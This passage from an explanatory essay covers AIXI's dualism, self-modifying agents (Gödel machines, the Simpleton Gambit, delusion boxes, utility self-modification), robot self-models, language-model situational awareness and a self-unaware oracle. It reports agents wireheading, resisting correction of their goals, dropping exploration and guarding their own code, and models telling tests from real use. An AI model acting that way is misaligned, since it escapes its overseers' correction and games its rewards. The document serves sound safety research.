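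### Pain

One later reader of Bensinger's dialogue thought that sensors could replace the trainer. If heat sensors lower the robot's reward as it approaches a fire, the punishment comes whether or not anyone is watching, and the simplest prediction is that going closer will lower the reward further. The reader asked how a hypothesis that there is a pot of gold in the lava could ever gain enough weight to override that prediction.

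People have sensors of this kind. Another commenter said that pain keeps most people from doing suicidally stupid things, and asked why AIXI should need anything better. Bensinger answered that pain does not stop people from texting while driving or drinking too much. When people don't reason abstractly about death, they depend on what evolution prepared them for, much as a Cartesian AI would depend on its supervisors.

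Pain does not require a concept of oneself. When someone asked Wyeth how to explain to AIXI which part of the world is its body, he answered that nobody would have to. Engineers must give AIXI a reward mechanism anyway, and they can connect it to damage sensors in the robot. AIXI would receive the signals long before it knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid their causes as its model of the world improved. But the engineers have to decide where to put the sensors, so a magnet that erases the robot's memory causes no pain unless someone has thought of magnets. The sensors also give no warning of an anvil overhead, because they respond only once it lands.

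*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, treats pain as one example of a fast signal shaped by a slower process. Death is a reliable test of behaviour, but it provides very little information to learn from. A business that learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would get a single bit of feedback on billions of decisions. Evolution can learn from such feedback because it works on many individuals, and it gives them faster signals that can be wrong but arrive in time to be useful. On this account, a person who pulls a hand out of the fire is using information that came from the deaths of earlier animals. A newly built AI has no such ancestors, so its designers have to supply the information.

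Gwern also challenged Hutter's argument that dualism has done people no harm. Humans prove that an agent can avoid anvils without a hard-wired signal such as pain only if they manage without pain, and Gwern's evidence is that they don't. Some people who feel no pain have blinded themselves by poking themselves in the eye to see how others would react. Others have kept walking on injured feet until they lost their legs to infection. *the search for non opioid painkiller* (2025) quotes an account of a boy in Pakistan with this condition. The researcher Woods had learned of the boy, but when Woods went back, the boy's doctors said he had jumped off a roof on his fourteenth birthday to impress his friends and died soon afterwards.

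The boy presumably knew that he had a body and that people die, which suggests that these beliefs are not always enough to keep someone safe. But a few cases cannot show how much pain protects people, and teenagers who feel pain also take foolish risks to impress their friends.

Wyeth did not think he or Hutter had made the argument Gwern was attacking, but he agreed that including something like pain would be wise. Without it, engineers would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it had learned enough, partly from the supervised tampering he proposes, to protect its hardware. After that, he expects a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single-minded goal would not injure itself as these people did, even without pain sensors.

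## What each choice means for self-modification

A computer can be changed deliberately as well as damaged by something like an anvil. Operators add memory and install new software, and an agent with access to its own files could rewrite its program. To decide whether a change is worth making, the agent must predict how it would act afterwards and what would result. A description of its hardware is not enough for this unless the agent also connects that hardware to its own later decisions.

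Suppose a robot earns 10 points each time it reaches its charger. Its slow processor often makes it plan badly, so it succeeds on only 6 trips out of 10. A faster processor would raise this to 9 out of 10 but deduct 1 point per trip. A robot that takes into account how its processor affects its later choices expects an average of 8 points per trip with the upgrade and 6 without, so it takes the upgrade. A robot that plans as AIXI does assumes that it will choose the best action at every step with either processor. It expects 9 points with the upgrade and 10 without, so it keeps the old processor. The same assumption is why the robot went past the magnet on its way to the safe.

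### Training an agent to want upgrades

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes that trainers reward AIXI whenever it begins to change its hardware in a way that looks like an upgrade. AIXI would soon learn how to earn more of these rewards. Bensinger answers, as he does about dangers, that the agent would only learn to predict its trainers. It would still not understand that an upgrade changes its future actions, and through them the world. If it found a better design that its trainers would not recognise as an improvement, it would have no reason to adopt it, so the trainers could not use its intelligence to help improve it.

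Bensinger concludes that a Cartesian agent would not undergo an intelligence explosion, in which each version of an AI designs a more capable one, unless the agent or its programmers first found the change that removes its Cartesianism. But he thinks that if AIXI were building other, computable AIs to operate in the world, it would soon learn not to make them Cartesian.

Experience with different processor speeds may not teach AIXI the effects of upgrades, though a defender can argue that it would learn them as it learns anything else. If engineers switched its processor between fast and slow during training, it would earn more reward in the fast weeks, but a Cartesian agent can already explain this by the better actions it took in those weeks. Its hypotheses receive the actions as input, so a hypothesis that also includes the processor takes more bits and predicts the rewards no better.

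The hardened, off-policy version of AIXI might do better if it came to regard its poorer choices in the slow weeks as corrupted. Wyeth suggested that this might happen but could not prove that it would, because the recomputed choices might not converge as computing power grows.

One of Wyeth's readers pointed out that upgrades may be harder to predict than damage. An agent that plans ten steps ahead can find out how it would act with half its computing power by running itself with five steps of planning. It can't find out what it would do with twenty steps, because it would need the upgrade to run the test. It could extrapolate from how its performance has grown with computing power, but this would be weak evidence about a version ten times as capable that then upgraded itself again. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand, and he considers it an open question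 whether this version of AIXI can pursue additional computing power.

Learning by trial and error is also dangerous when the agent can edit the program that does the learning. The LessWrong discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI* concerns a game that an agent can win only by changing its own code so that it has to carry out a promised trade. AIXItl cannot do this, and one remedy would be to let its output overwrite its source code. A commenter expected that such an agent would almost immediately replace itself with a successor that did nothing useful. He expected the same of any agent, AIXI variant or not, that starts without detailed information about its environment. He thought the winning program succeeded because its designer knew the rules of the game.

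### The Gödel machine

The designers of a Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), give it axioms describing how its hardware and software produce its behaviour, so it doesn't have to learn this. One part of the program works on the machine's task by any method the designers choose, while another part, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the program. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

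The proofs start from six groups of axioms:

- Hardware axioms specify how the machine's internal state changes from one cycle to the next. One of them might state that the instruction pointer, which marks the machine's place in its program, increases by 1 unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms give the cost of every instruction and physical action, and the value of inputs such as a signal that the robot has hit an obstacle.
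- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine. They may allow any computable process.
- Uncertainty axioms supply arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.
- Initial state axioms list what the machine's memory contains at the start, including all of its software.
- Utility axioms define the goal, for example the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

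The software can include a complete description of itself, using the quining technique that Kosoy mentioned. The designers therefore fix the machine's hardware and starting program, but they can leave it to learn about most of the outside world.

Suppose that a Gödel machine controls a robot with 10 million cycles left to run, and that one subroutine of its proof searcher will use 4 million of them. (The figures are invented.) The proof searcher tries out small programs called proof techniques, and shorter ones generally get more time. One of them leads to a rewrite as follows:

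1. The technique reads the subroutine from memory and writes a version that runs twice as fast. It stores this version, with instructions for installing it, in a part of memory called *switchprog*.
2. It then builds a proof. The initial state axioms establish what the old subroutine is, the hardware axioms how long each version takes, and the reward and utility axioms what the time is worth. Installing the new version takes 5,000 cycles and saves 2 million.
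3. The proof ends with a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)].$$

4. An instruction called *check* confirms that the last line of the proof has this form and that there is still time before $t_1$. It sets the switchbit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and hands control to *switchprog*, which overwrites the old subroutine.

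In the target theorem, $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its environment, and $u$ is expected utility. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the switchbit, a single bit in memory, has the value shown. The theorem states that switching at time $t_1$ has higher expected utility than not switching. The machine doesn't need to know either utility exactly, only to prove which is larger.

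If the switchbit stays at 0, the machine keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side includes the value of all those later chances. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The proof must also account for any further rewrites by the new software. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is worth more as measured by the current one.

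Schmidhuber also sees no reason why the machine should not improve its hardware. If it expected to live for 100 years, it might prove that spending 10 of them on building a faster computer would be worthwhile. For that, it would need axioms about its environment strong enough for it to prove how the new computer would behave.

### When a hardware axiom is false

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but its conclusion holds for a physical machine only if they are also true. Suppose one axiom states that a memory cell keeps its contents until the program overwrites them, but one bank of memory actually loses bits when it gets hot. As a precaution, the original software stores three copies of itself and compares them every hour.

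The machine can prove from the false axiom that the copies will never differ and that comparing them wastes time, so it deletes the two spare copies and the comparison code. Every step of the proof is valid, and every rewrite so far has been optimal according to the axioms. On the first hot day, the remaining copy loses some bits and the robot stops working.

The machine might instead detect the error before it deletes anything. One of its instructions reads a part of memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem. Suppose it reads a 0 in a cell where the axioms imply a 1. The machine has proved a contradiction, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. That includes the target theorem for every possible *switchprog*, even one that erases all the software. Schmidhuber's theorem excludes this case by assuming consistency. Similarly, Cai, with its bridge axiom,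 could not update when an observation contradicted every hypothesis it had.

The machine can revise its axioms, but this may not correct a false one. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine replaces or supplements its original axioms with theorems that follow from them. If one of the original axioms were false, the machine would still treat it as true in any argument for keeping it.

Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and recommends that a realistic Gödel machine use probabilistic axioms. If an axiom states that a cell loses its contents in one hour out of a million, an unexpected 0 is unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom. The machine may also be able to prove that the spare copies are worth keeping. But if the true rate in hot weather is one hour in a hundred, the axiom will still mislead the machine. The designers could avoid this by stating only that the rate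 is unknown and letting the machine estimate it. Schmidhuber allows this kind of uncertainty about the environment. If designers extend it to the hardware, the machine learns part of what it believes about its body from observation.

True axioms can still be too weak or too strong. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that approve a change only with a proof. They warn that if an agent's method of reasoning about its successors is too powerful, it leads to inconsistency, and the agent may then approve obviously bad changes. An agent with too weak a method can't approve even obviously good ones.

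The difficulty comes from results like Gödel's about self-reference. Suppose the successor will use the same axioms as the agent and act on whatever it proves. The agent can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so the natural approach is to rely on the general principle that whatever these axioms prove is true. But no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this principle about itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and argues that people couldn't do much about such cases either.

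### Testing changes instead of proving them

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Recent systems named after it, the Darwin- and Huxley-Gödel Machines, use tests in place of proofs. A program edits its own code, runs a set of programming tests, keeps the version that passes more of them, and repeats. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) reports that these systems set the standard for open-source programming agents, but improve for a while and then level off. Where they level off depends on how good the system is and how well the tests measure improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers there and at Nvidia and Flower Labs have developed a method that lets such agents keep improving instead of leveling off.

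These systems support the reply to Bensinger that an agent can discover the effects of upgrades by experience. They need no axioms about hardware and no proof that a new version will work. But an edit that ruins one version does little harm in these systems, because the procedure discards that version and continues from another, whereas the robot in the earlier examples had only one body and one life. Tests also miss any effect they don't measure. For example, if the three-copy robot took its programming tests in a cool laboratory, a version without the spare copies would pass just as many and run faster.

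### The Simpleton Gambit

An agent might also damage itself in exchange for a reward. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers agents like AIXI that can change their own code, in an environment that can read the code but not alter it. It compares four agents that seek, respectively, reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge. It introduces the Simpleton Gambit to examine whether such agents would change themselves to their own detriment. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get in any other way, if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except a default action.

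Suppose a robot expects to earn 1,000 points in the rest of its life. A stranger offers it 5,000 points if it replaces its program with one that always outputs 0 and earns nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the offer is genuine, a robot that understands the exchange should accept if

$$5000\,p > 1000, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > 20\%.$$

A robot that does not connect its program to its later actions expects to earn its usual 1,000 points on top of any payment. It values accepting at $1000 + 5000p$, so it accepts however unlikely the offer is to be genuine. At a probability of 1 per cent, it expects 1,050 points from accepting, when the true average is 50. A robot that understands the exchange is protected from bad offers, but if it maximizes reward, it will still turn itself into a simpleton when the payment is certain and large enough.

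Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper, observe that the possibility of such changes makes an agent mortal, since it can lose the ability to pursue its goal. They also let the environment change the code. In simplified notation, the value of action $a$ after history $h$ is then

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,c}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\big[w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\big].$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $c$ is the code it has after the action, and $h'$ is the history so far, including both. $\rho$ is the agent's beliefs, $u$ is the utility of $h'$, and $w$ is the weight of that step. The last term uses $c(h')$, the action that the new code will choose, so a damaged program lowers the value of any action that leads to it, as in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

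Ring and Orseau connect reward-seeking with survival. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts before they arrive. In a simplified case, the agent's code can only be the original or a simple program that always sets the reward to 0. The best reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. It then gets 1 as long as its code is intact and 0 otherwise. This is exactly the utility function of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, so the two agents behave in the same way. An agent that understands its own program might therefore protect it to keep getting rewards that no longer relate to its task. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's proofs would not prevent it from using the delusion box, because using the box changes its percepts but not its utility function.

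### Three ways to value the future

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to keep its goals, because a future version with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true. In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step. An agent that wants to stay as it is selects its current policy or utility function.

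Let $\pi$ and $u$ be the agent's present policy and utility function, and let $\pi'$ and $u'$ be the ones that action $a$ would install. The history after the next percept is $h'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. The three kinds of agent value $a$ as follows:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u'(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$
$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$
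$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the agent might observe next, and $V$ is the value of everything after that, calculated the same way. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have.

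Suppose a rover on Mars has to free some storage space. It has 100 days left and its work earns 0.6 points a day, out of a maximum of 1. It can delete some old photographs, delete the program that decides where it drives, or replace the program that scores its work with one line that always gives 1. All three free the same amount of space. The rover does no useful work after either of the last two. If every day counts equally, the agents value the options as follows:

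| Kind of rover | Delete photographs | Delete driving program | Always score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The ignorant rover has no reason to keep one file over another, so it may delete its driving program by accident. If that program were slightly larger than the photographs and freeing the extra space earned half a point, the rover would delete it on purpose and expect to drive as usual the next day.

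Everitt and colleagues prove that the same happens in general. Installing a utility function that gives everything the highest score is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two actions that differ only in how they modify the agent. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

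The proof for realistic agents proceeds step by step. Suppose the agent's present policy is optimal and the agent is considering a successor that would choose a worse action after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than one that would choose the best action. An optimal policy therefore doesn't install it. The same argument applies to whatever successor the agent does install.

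Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement, and it never changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result also holds for ignorant agents. A rule against changes that bring no gain would protect the ignorant rover when the files are the same size, but not when the driving program is larger.

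### Self-knowledge and stable goals

Before modifying itself, an agent needs to predict how the change would affect its behaviour and judge the result by its present goals. Believing that it is a physical thing helps only with the prediction. Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its future policy would still give itself an easier goal. They describe agents built on a dualistic view of the world as typically ignorant, meaning that they don't account for how self-modification would change their future policy. An agent might also have an accurate model of self-modification and still use the ignorant formula to choose its actions.

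The ignorant rover needs very little self-knowledge to avoid the accident. If it gives a probability of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that the driving program controls its later actions, it expects 59.4 points after deleting the program and 60 after deleting the photographs. It will therefore delete the photographs, as long as deleting the larger file is worth less than 0.6 extra points. The designer has to include the hypothesis and let the rover use it in planning, but needs to favour it only if self-damaging changes also bring noticeable benefits.

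The theorems don't settle whether this knowledge should be innate. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows what each modification does, and they call a general ability to learn this an important next step. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard takes a step of this kind with agents that learn models of how they calculate future values. Until such an agent has learned enough, it can have the same accidents as the ignorant rover.

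Stable goals can also be dangerous. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. This is one reason to consider withholding self-knowledge from an AI. If the designers meant it to learn its goals gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning, because that serves its present goals. It may also remove any random exploration they built in, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

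The theorem about realistic agents also requires that an agent's percepts not depend on how it has modified itself. A stranger who reads the agent's code and pays for a change, as in the Simpleton Gambit, breaks this condition. So does a trading partner who will deal only with an agent that has rewritten itself to keep its promises. In these cases, an agent with realistic beliefs may have good reason to adopt a policy it would otherwise reject.

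These models also leave out the most obvious reason to modify oneself, to think better. Orseau and Ring's agents run on an infinitely fast device outside the world, and those of Everitt and colleagues are perfectly rational. An agent that already finds the best policy gains nothing from a faster processor, so it has no reason to accept even the smallest risk to its goals. The Gödel machine does account for the time its own thinking takes, but it rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful.

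An agent with limited computing power and no proof of what an upgrade will do would have to weigh the gain against the risk. Suppose an upgrade would raise the rover's earnings from 60 points to 90, but with a 10 per cent chance of changing its goals so that it earns nothing. The rover would earn 81 points on average with the upgrade. A realistic rover would therefore accept it to serve its current goals, even though it might lose them.

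## Evidence from robots and language models

Engineers have built robots that work out the shape of their own bodies. Engineers can use them to test one part of the question: whether a robot copes better with a change to its body when it is given a model of that body or when it learns one. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) calls a description of a robot's shape and structure a self-model if the robot can update it at any time without human help.

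### A robot that tested its own shape

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported the best-known early example in 2006. Their four-legged robot had eight motorised joints, each with an angle sensor, and two sensors for the tilt of its main body. They gave it a simulator and let it consider any flat arrangement of eight limbs, including long chains and branching trees, but did not tell it which arrangement was its own.

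The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. It then searched for 15 candidate models of its body that would have tilted the same way, and looked for the next movement for which their predictions differed most. If half the models predict a tilt to the left and half a tilt to the right, the result will count against half of them. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes this as two loops, one that selects actions and one that selects models. After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to design a way of walking.

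Bongard and his colleagues ran this procedure 30 times, and it found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 runs. Two versions that chose their movements at random found it in 7 and 8 runs. All three used about 250,000 simulated trials per run, so the robot replaced most physical experiments with calculation. Bongard and his colleagues noted that learning to walk by physical trial and error takes hundreds or thousands of tests.

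Even the best version was wrong more often than right. The robot could not compare its model with its true shape, but it could check how closely its candidate models agreed. Across the 30 runs, those with more agreement tended to have smaller errors, though the correlation was only 0.43. The researchers took the model from the run with the most agreement, and the gaits they designed with it moved the real robot forward, though not exactly as far as the model predicted.

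They then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving it 9.7 centimetres long. Starting from its best model, the robot estimated the leg's new length with an average error of 2.2 centimetres. The versions with random movements were off by 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres. The robot then used its corrected model to find a new gait and moved forward again.

After the damage, the robot could change the sizes of its limbs in the model but not their arrangement. This restriction made the search easier and still let the model represent a broken leg. If someone had reattached the leg in another place, no model the robot could consider would have been correct, for the same reason that Cai could not recover from a false bridge axiom.

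### Learning a body from pictures

Lipson's group later replaced the tilt sensors with cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict whether a robot's body would fill a given point in space when its joints were at given angles. They recorded a four-jointed arm with five depth cameras while it moved at random. The model was accurate to about one per cent of the workspace, and the robot could use it to reach a target around an obstacle. The robot could also detect damage, identify what had changed, and update its model with limited new data.

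In two studies, one camera was enough for a robot to learn a model of itself. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, mounted the camera on a robot with 12 joints, which learned from the changing view how its commands made it travel. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, placed an ordinary camera a metre from a four-jointed arm, like a mirror. The arm moved through its range of positions in steps of nine degrees while the camera took 12,000 pictures. The researchers used 10,000 of them to train and tune the model and 2,000 to test it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published this second study in 2025.

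To imitate damage, the researchers replaced one part of the arm with a printed, bent version. The robot detected the change because the pictures no longer matched the model's predictions. The researchers then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new pictures, and its predictions moved back towards the arm's true shape. They measured the improvement by comparing predicted and real pictures.

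Hu, Lin and Lipson present the method as needing no prior knowledge of how the arm moves, but they did supply some. Before the network sees a point $X$ in space, a formula turns the point back by the rotations of the first two joints:

$$X' = \big(R_{\text{pitch}}(A_1)\,R_{\text{yaw}}(A_0)\big)^{-1} X,$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the angles of those joints. This makes it look as though the camera had moved around a robot whose base stood still. The formula is correct only if the first joint turns the arm sideways and the second tilts it, which the designers knew because they had built it that way. If one of these two joints had bent, instead of a part further along the arm, the formula itself would have been wrong.

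They also painted the arm black and blue and placed it in front of a plain background, so that a colour filter could remove everything else from the pictures. Most of each filtered picture was empty, so the network often settled on predicting an entirely empty one, which is right for nearly every pixel but implies that the robot takes up no space. The designers restarted the training whenever this happened, and focused it on the middle of the picture for the first 200 rounds.

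### A learned model against an engineer's

Direct comparisons with an engineer's model are rarer. Chen and Tan (2026) made one in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, using a real arm with six joints. They gave the robot the order in which its joints connect, but not the position or direction of each joint's axis. The robot moved one joint at a time while an outside camera tracked a marker on its hand. When only one joint moves, the hand's motion depends only on that joint's axis and angle, so the robot can calculate the axis directly. They compared the resulting model with the arm's nominal model, which they had also calibrated.

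| | Learned model | Engineers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in predicting where the hand is | 6.4 mm | 11.7 mm |
| Targets with a workable solution, out of 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Median reaching error on the 12 targets both completed | 6.0 mm | 4.8 mm |

The learned model made better predictions, but the arm reached targets more accurately with the engineers' model. The two models used different programs to turn a target into joint angles, so the last two rows reflect differences between the programs as well as the models. When visual feedback from the marker was used to correct the arm's movements, the learned model's median reaching error fell from 6.2 millimetres to 4.3. The test shows that a learned model can rival an engineered one, but it covers only one undamaged arm, so it doesn't show which works better when the arm changes.

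Chen and Tan also found that a robot can explain its observations well with a wrong model of its body. On a simulated arm, they compared two models that differed only in their joint axes. One had learned its axes from pictures and the other from measured movements of the hand. They produced almost equally good pictures of the robot, and which scored higher depended on whether the background was white or black. But the model that learned its axes from pictures misplaced the hand by 34 millimetres on average, compared with 2.5 for the other.

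Checking a plan inside the model doesn't reveal the error either. Both models calculated joint angles that should have brought the hand within about 0.03 millimetres of its targets. When the simulated arm used those angles, it missed by an average of 7.6 millimetres with one model and 2.3 millimetres with the other. On a simulated four-legged robot, wrong axes fitted the pictures better than the true ones for three of the twelve joints.

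A designer who lets a robot learn about its body from observation has to consider which observations it will get. One robot arm's cylindrical sixth link, for example, looks nearly the same however far it turns, so a camera gives little evidence that it turns at all. The researchers had to tell the model which part of the picture was that link.

### Damage in seconds, and damage in words

Two studies from 2026 deal with damage. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft robot wrist from six plastic lattice tubes. They cut struts with scissors, melted parts together and mended cuts with glue. The wrist has to estimate the force on it from how far it bends, and damage changes the relation between force and bending.

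They prepared the robot with more than six hours of recordings from intact and damaged tubes. A network learned to summarise any combination of cuts and burns, and the researchers picked 30 typical cases from these summaries. When the wrist suffers new damage, it predicts the force with a weighted sum,

$$y(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{30} a_i\, W(P, z_i),$$

where $P$ is the measured position, $z_i$ is one of the 30 cases, and $W(P,z_i)$ is the force that a tube in that condition would produce. The robot learns only the weights $a_i$. This resembles the weighted average $\xi$ with which a Bayesian agent predicts, except that the robot finds its weights by the best fit to recent data and they need not be probabilities.

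Learning is quick because so little remains to learn. A single tube needed 30 seconds of data and 7 seconds of computing, and its average error fell by 87 per cent. The whole wrist needed a minute of data. In a test where a robot arm had to slide the wrist along a curved surface by feel, the intact wrist kept contact for 85 per cent of the path. With one tube burnt and another cut, the wrist lost contact before the end, but after adapting it again kept contact for 85 per cent of the path over three trials.

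The designers supplied the experience of earlier damage, the positions of the tubes from the construction drawings, and true force readings from a separate sensor. But they could not have supplied the stiffness of the mended tubes, which differed from the original by about 9 per cent, some stiffer and some softer. Even an engineer who knew exactly where the glue was would have had to measure it.

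Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling*, give the robot a description of its damage in words. They argue that a vehicle that has to learn the effects of a burst tyre must first drive on it with a wrong model, perhaps near a cliff, where an error could be irreversible. They trained a network on simulated vehicles with punctured tyres, broken axles and other damage, each paired with a description. The network uses the description and the last two seconds of driving to predict the next half second.

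For vehicles with a broken axle, the model that received a description had a squared error of 0.26. The error of a model that received no description started at 2.02, rose to 2.51 after refitting on 20 seconds of new driving, and was still 1.73 after ten minutes. For vehicles that had fallen from a height, the model with the description had an error of 1.52, while the model without it had an error of 2.76 after ten minutes.

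The result seems to favor being told, but the comparison is uneven because the other models were trained only on undamaged vehicles, with neither descriptions nor examples of damage. Even on undamaged vehicles, the informed model's error was a third of that of a similar network trained only on such vehicles, and the description can hardly explain that difference.

A better measure of what the words contribute is what happens when they are false. Pokhrel and colleagues gave the network wrong descriptions in a separate set of trials:

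| True state of the vehicle | Error with the right description | Error with wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Broken axle | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Fall | 0.31 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| No damage | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.36 |
| Several tyres and suspensions | 0.19 | 0.21 to 0.23 |

The right description always gave the lowest error, but a wrong one raised it by less than a third. A vehicle with a broken axle did almost as well with a description that said it was undamaged, probably because the network can infer much of the damage from two seconds of driving data. The description then serves as a favoured hypothesis that the evidence can partly override, which is how Bensinger wanted an agent to hold any belief about its hardware. A false description would presumably have done more harm if the designers had fixed it and withheld the driving data.

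None of these studies compared an engineer's model with a learned one on the same damaged machine, which would be the most direct test. The results still favour a mixture of the two, because the fastest recoveries came from robots whose designers had supplied a set of possible bodies and left the robots to identify which one they had.

### What the robots never had to learn

All these robots learn what their bodies are like, but none has to discover that it has a body. Bongard's robot could only choose among models of a body with eight limbs. Hu, Lin and Lipson's robot received pictures from which the designers had removed everything except the robot. None of the robots could represent the possibility that the arm in the picture belonged to another robot, or that they themselves had no bodies and were only receiving signals.

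Their self-models also leave out the computer that runs them. Pokhrel and colleagues tested their network on a physical one-tenth-scale vehicle, but the network ran on a separate computer connected wirelessly. An anvil could have crushed the vehicle without touching the computer that made the predictions. For the anvil problem, that computer was the system's body, and the self-model did not include it. A robot can therefore recover from losing a leg and still be unable to predict what Bensinger wanted it to predict when something threatens its processor.

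### What language models know about themselves

Unlike robots, language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no limbs to model, but their developers tell them what they are. They are trained to call themselves AI systems, and the instructions that precede a conversation often include the model's name and the date. They could work out more about themselves from their training text, which contains a lot about computers, data centres and earlier language models.

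Rudolf Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to measure language models' knowledge of themselves and their situation. Some of its more than 13,000 questions test whether a model can recognise text it wrote or predict its own behaviour. Others concern its present situation, such as whether a prompt comes from a developer's test or an ordinary user. A model could answer the first kind from memory, but it must infer the answer to the second from the prompt. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best scored far below people on some tasks.

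The same study compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After the training, they did better on questions about themselves but not on tests of general knowledge. This suggests that telling models about themselves helps, although the training may also have taught them to use what they already knew.

An experiment from 2025 separates being told from inferring more cleanly. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code or making risky economic choices, but the examples never described the behaviour. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models could describe it, and one stated that the code it wrote was insecure. They must have learned this from the training itself. But it is a fact about how they behave, and their developers had already taught them that they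 were AI systems.

To test whether models recognise their present situation, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked them to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. In random pairs with one transcript of each kind, the best model rated the test transcript as the likelier test 83 per cent of the time. People managed 92 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Neither study tests whether a model with no information about language models would conclude that it runs on a physical machine. That result would bear directly on whether to tell an AI that it is physical or let it learn this from observation.

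### Leaving the AI ignorant

A designer could also try to keep the AI from knowing that it is a physical thing. One reason, from Everitt and colleagues' results, is that an agent that understands how its program affects its future may resist correction. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, proposed an oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions. It would learn to predict text and other data from the internet, and its picture of the world would contain no special entry for itself.

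Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It might know from the news that an AI project uses this supercomputer, but it would never conclude that the project is "me". To get a cure for cancer, its operators would have it search its model for the most likely course of events in which somebody finds one within ten years, and then read out the description. Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it is a physical calculation could not want to preserve itself or manipulate anyone. Programmers might enforce this ignorance by marking some data as world-model and other data as self-knowledge, and keeping the two apart.

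Byrnes noticed a complication with the second question, the one about Alzheimer's disease. Once newspapers have reported the cancer cure, the oracle has information about a famous oracle in Mexico, which is the oracle itself, and will include that machine's behavior in its predictions. Its answer about Alzheimer's might describe scientists who consult the famous oracle, so the answer would depend on a prediction of that same answer. Byrnes suggested asking only for cures found by people with no access to such a machine.

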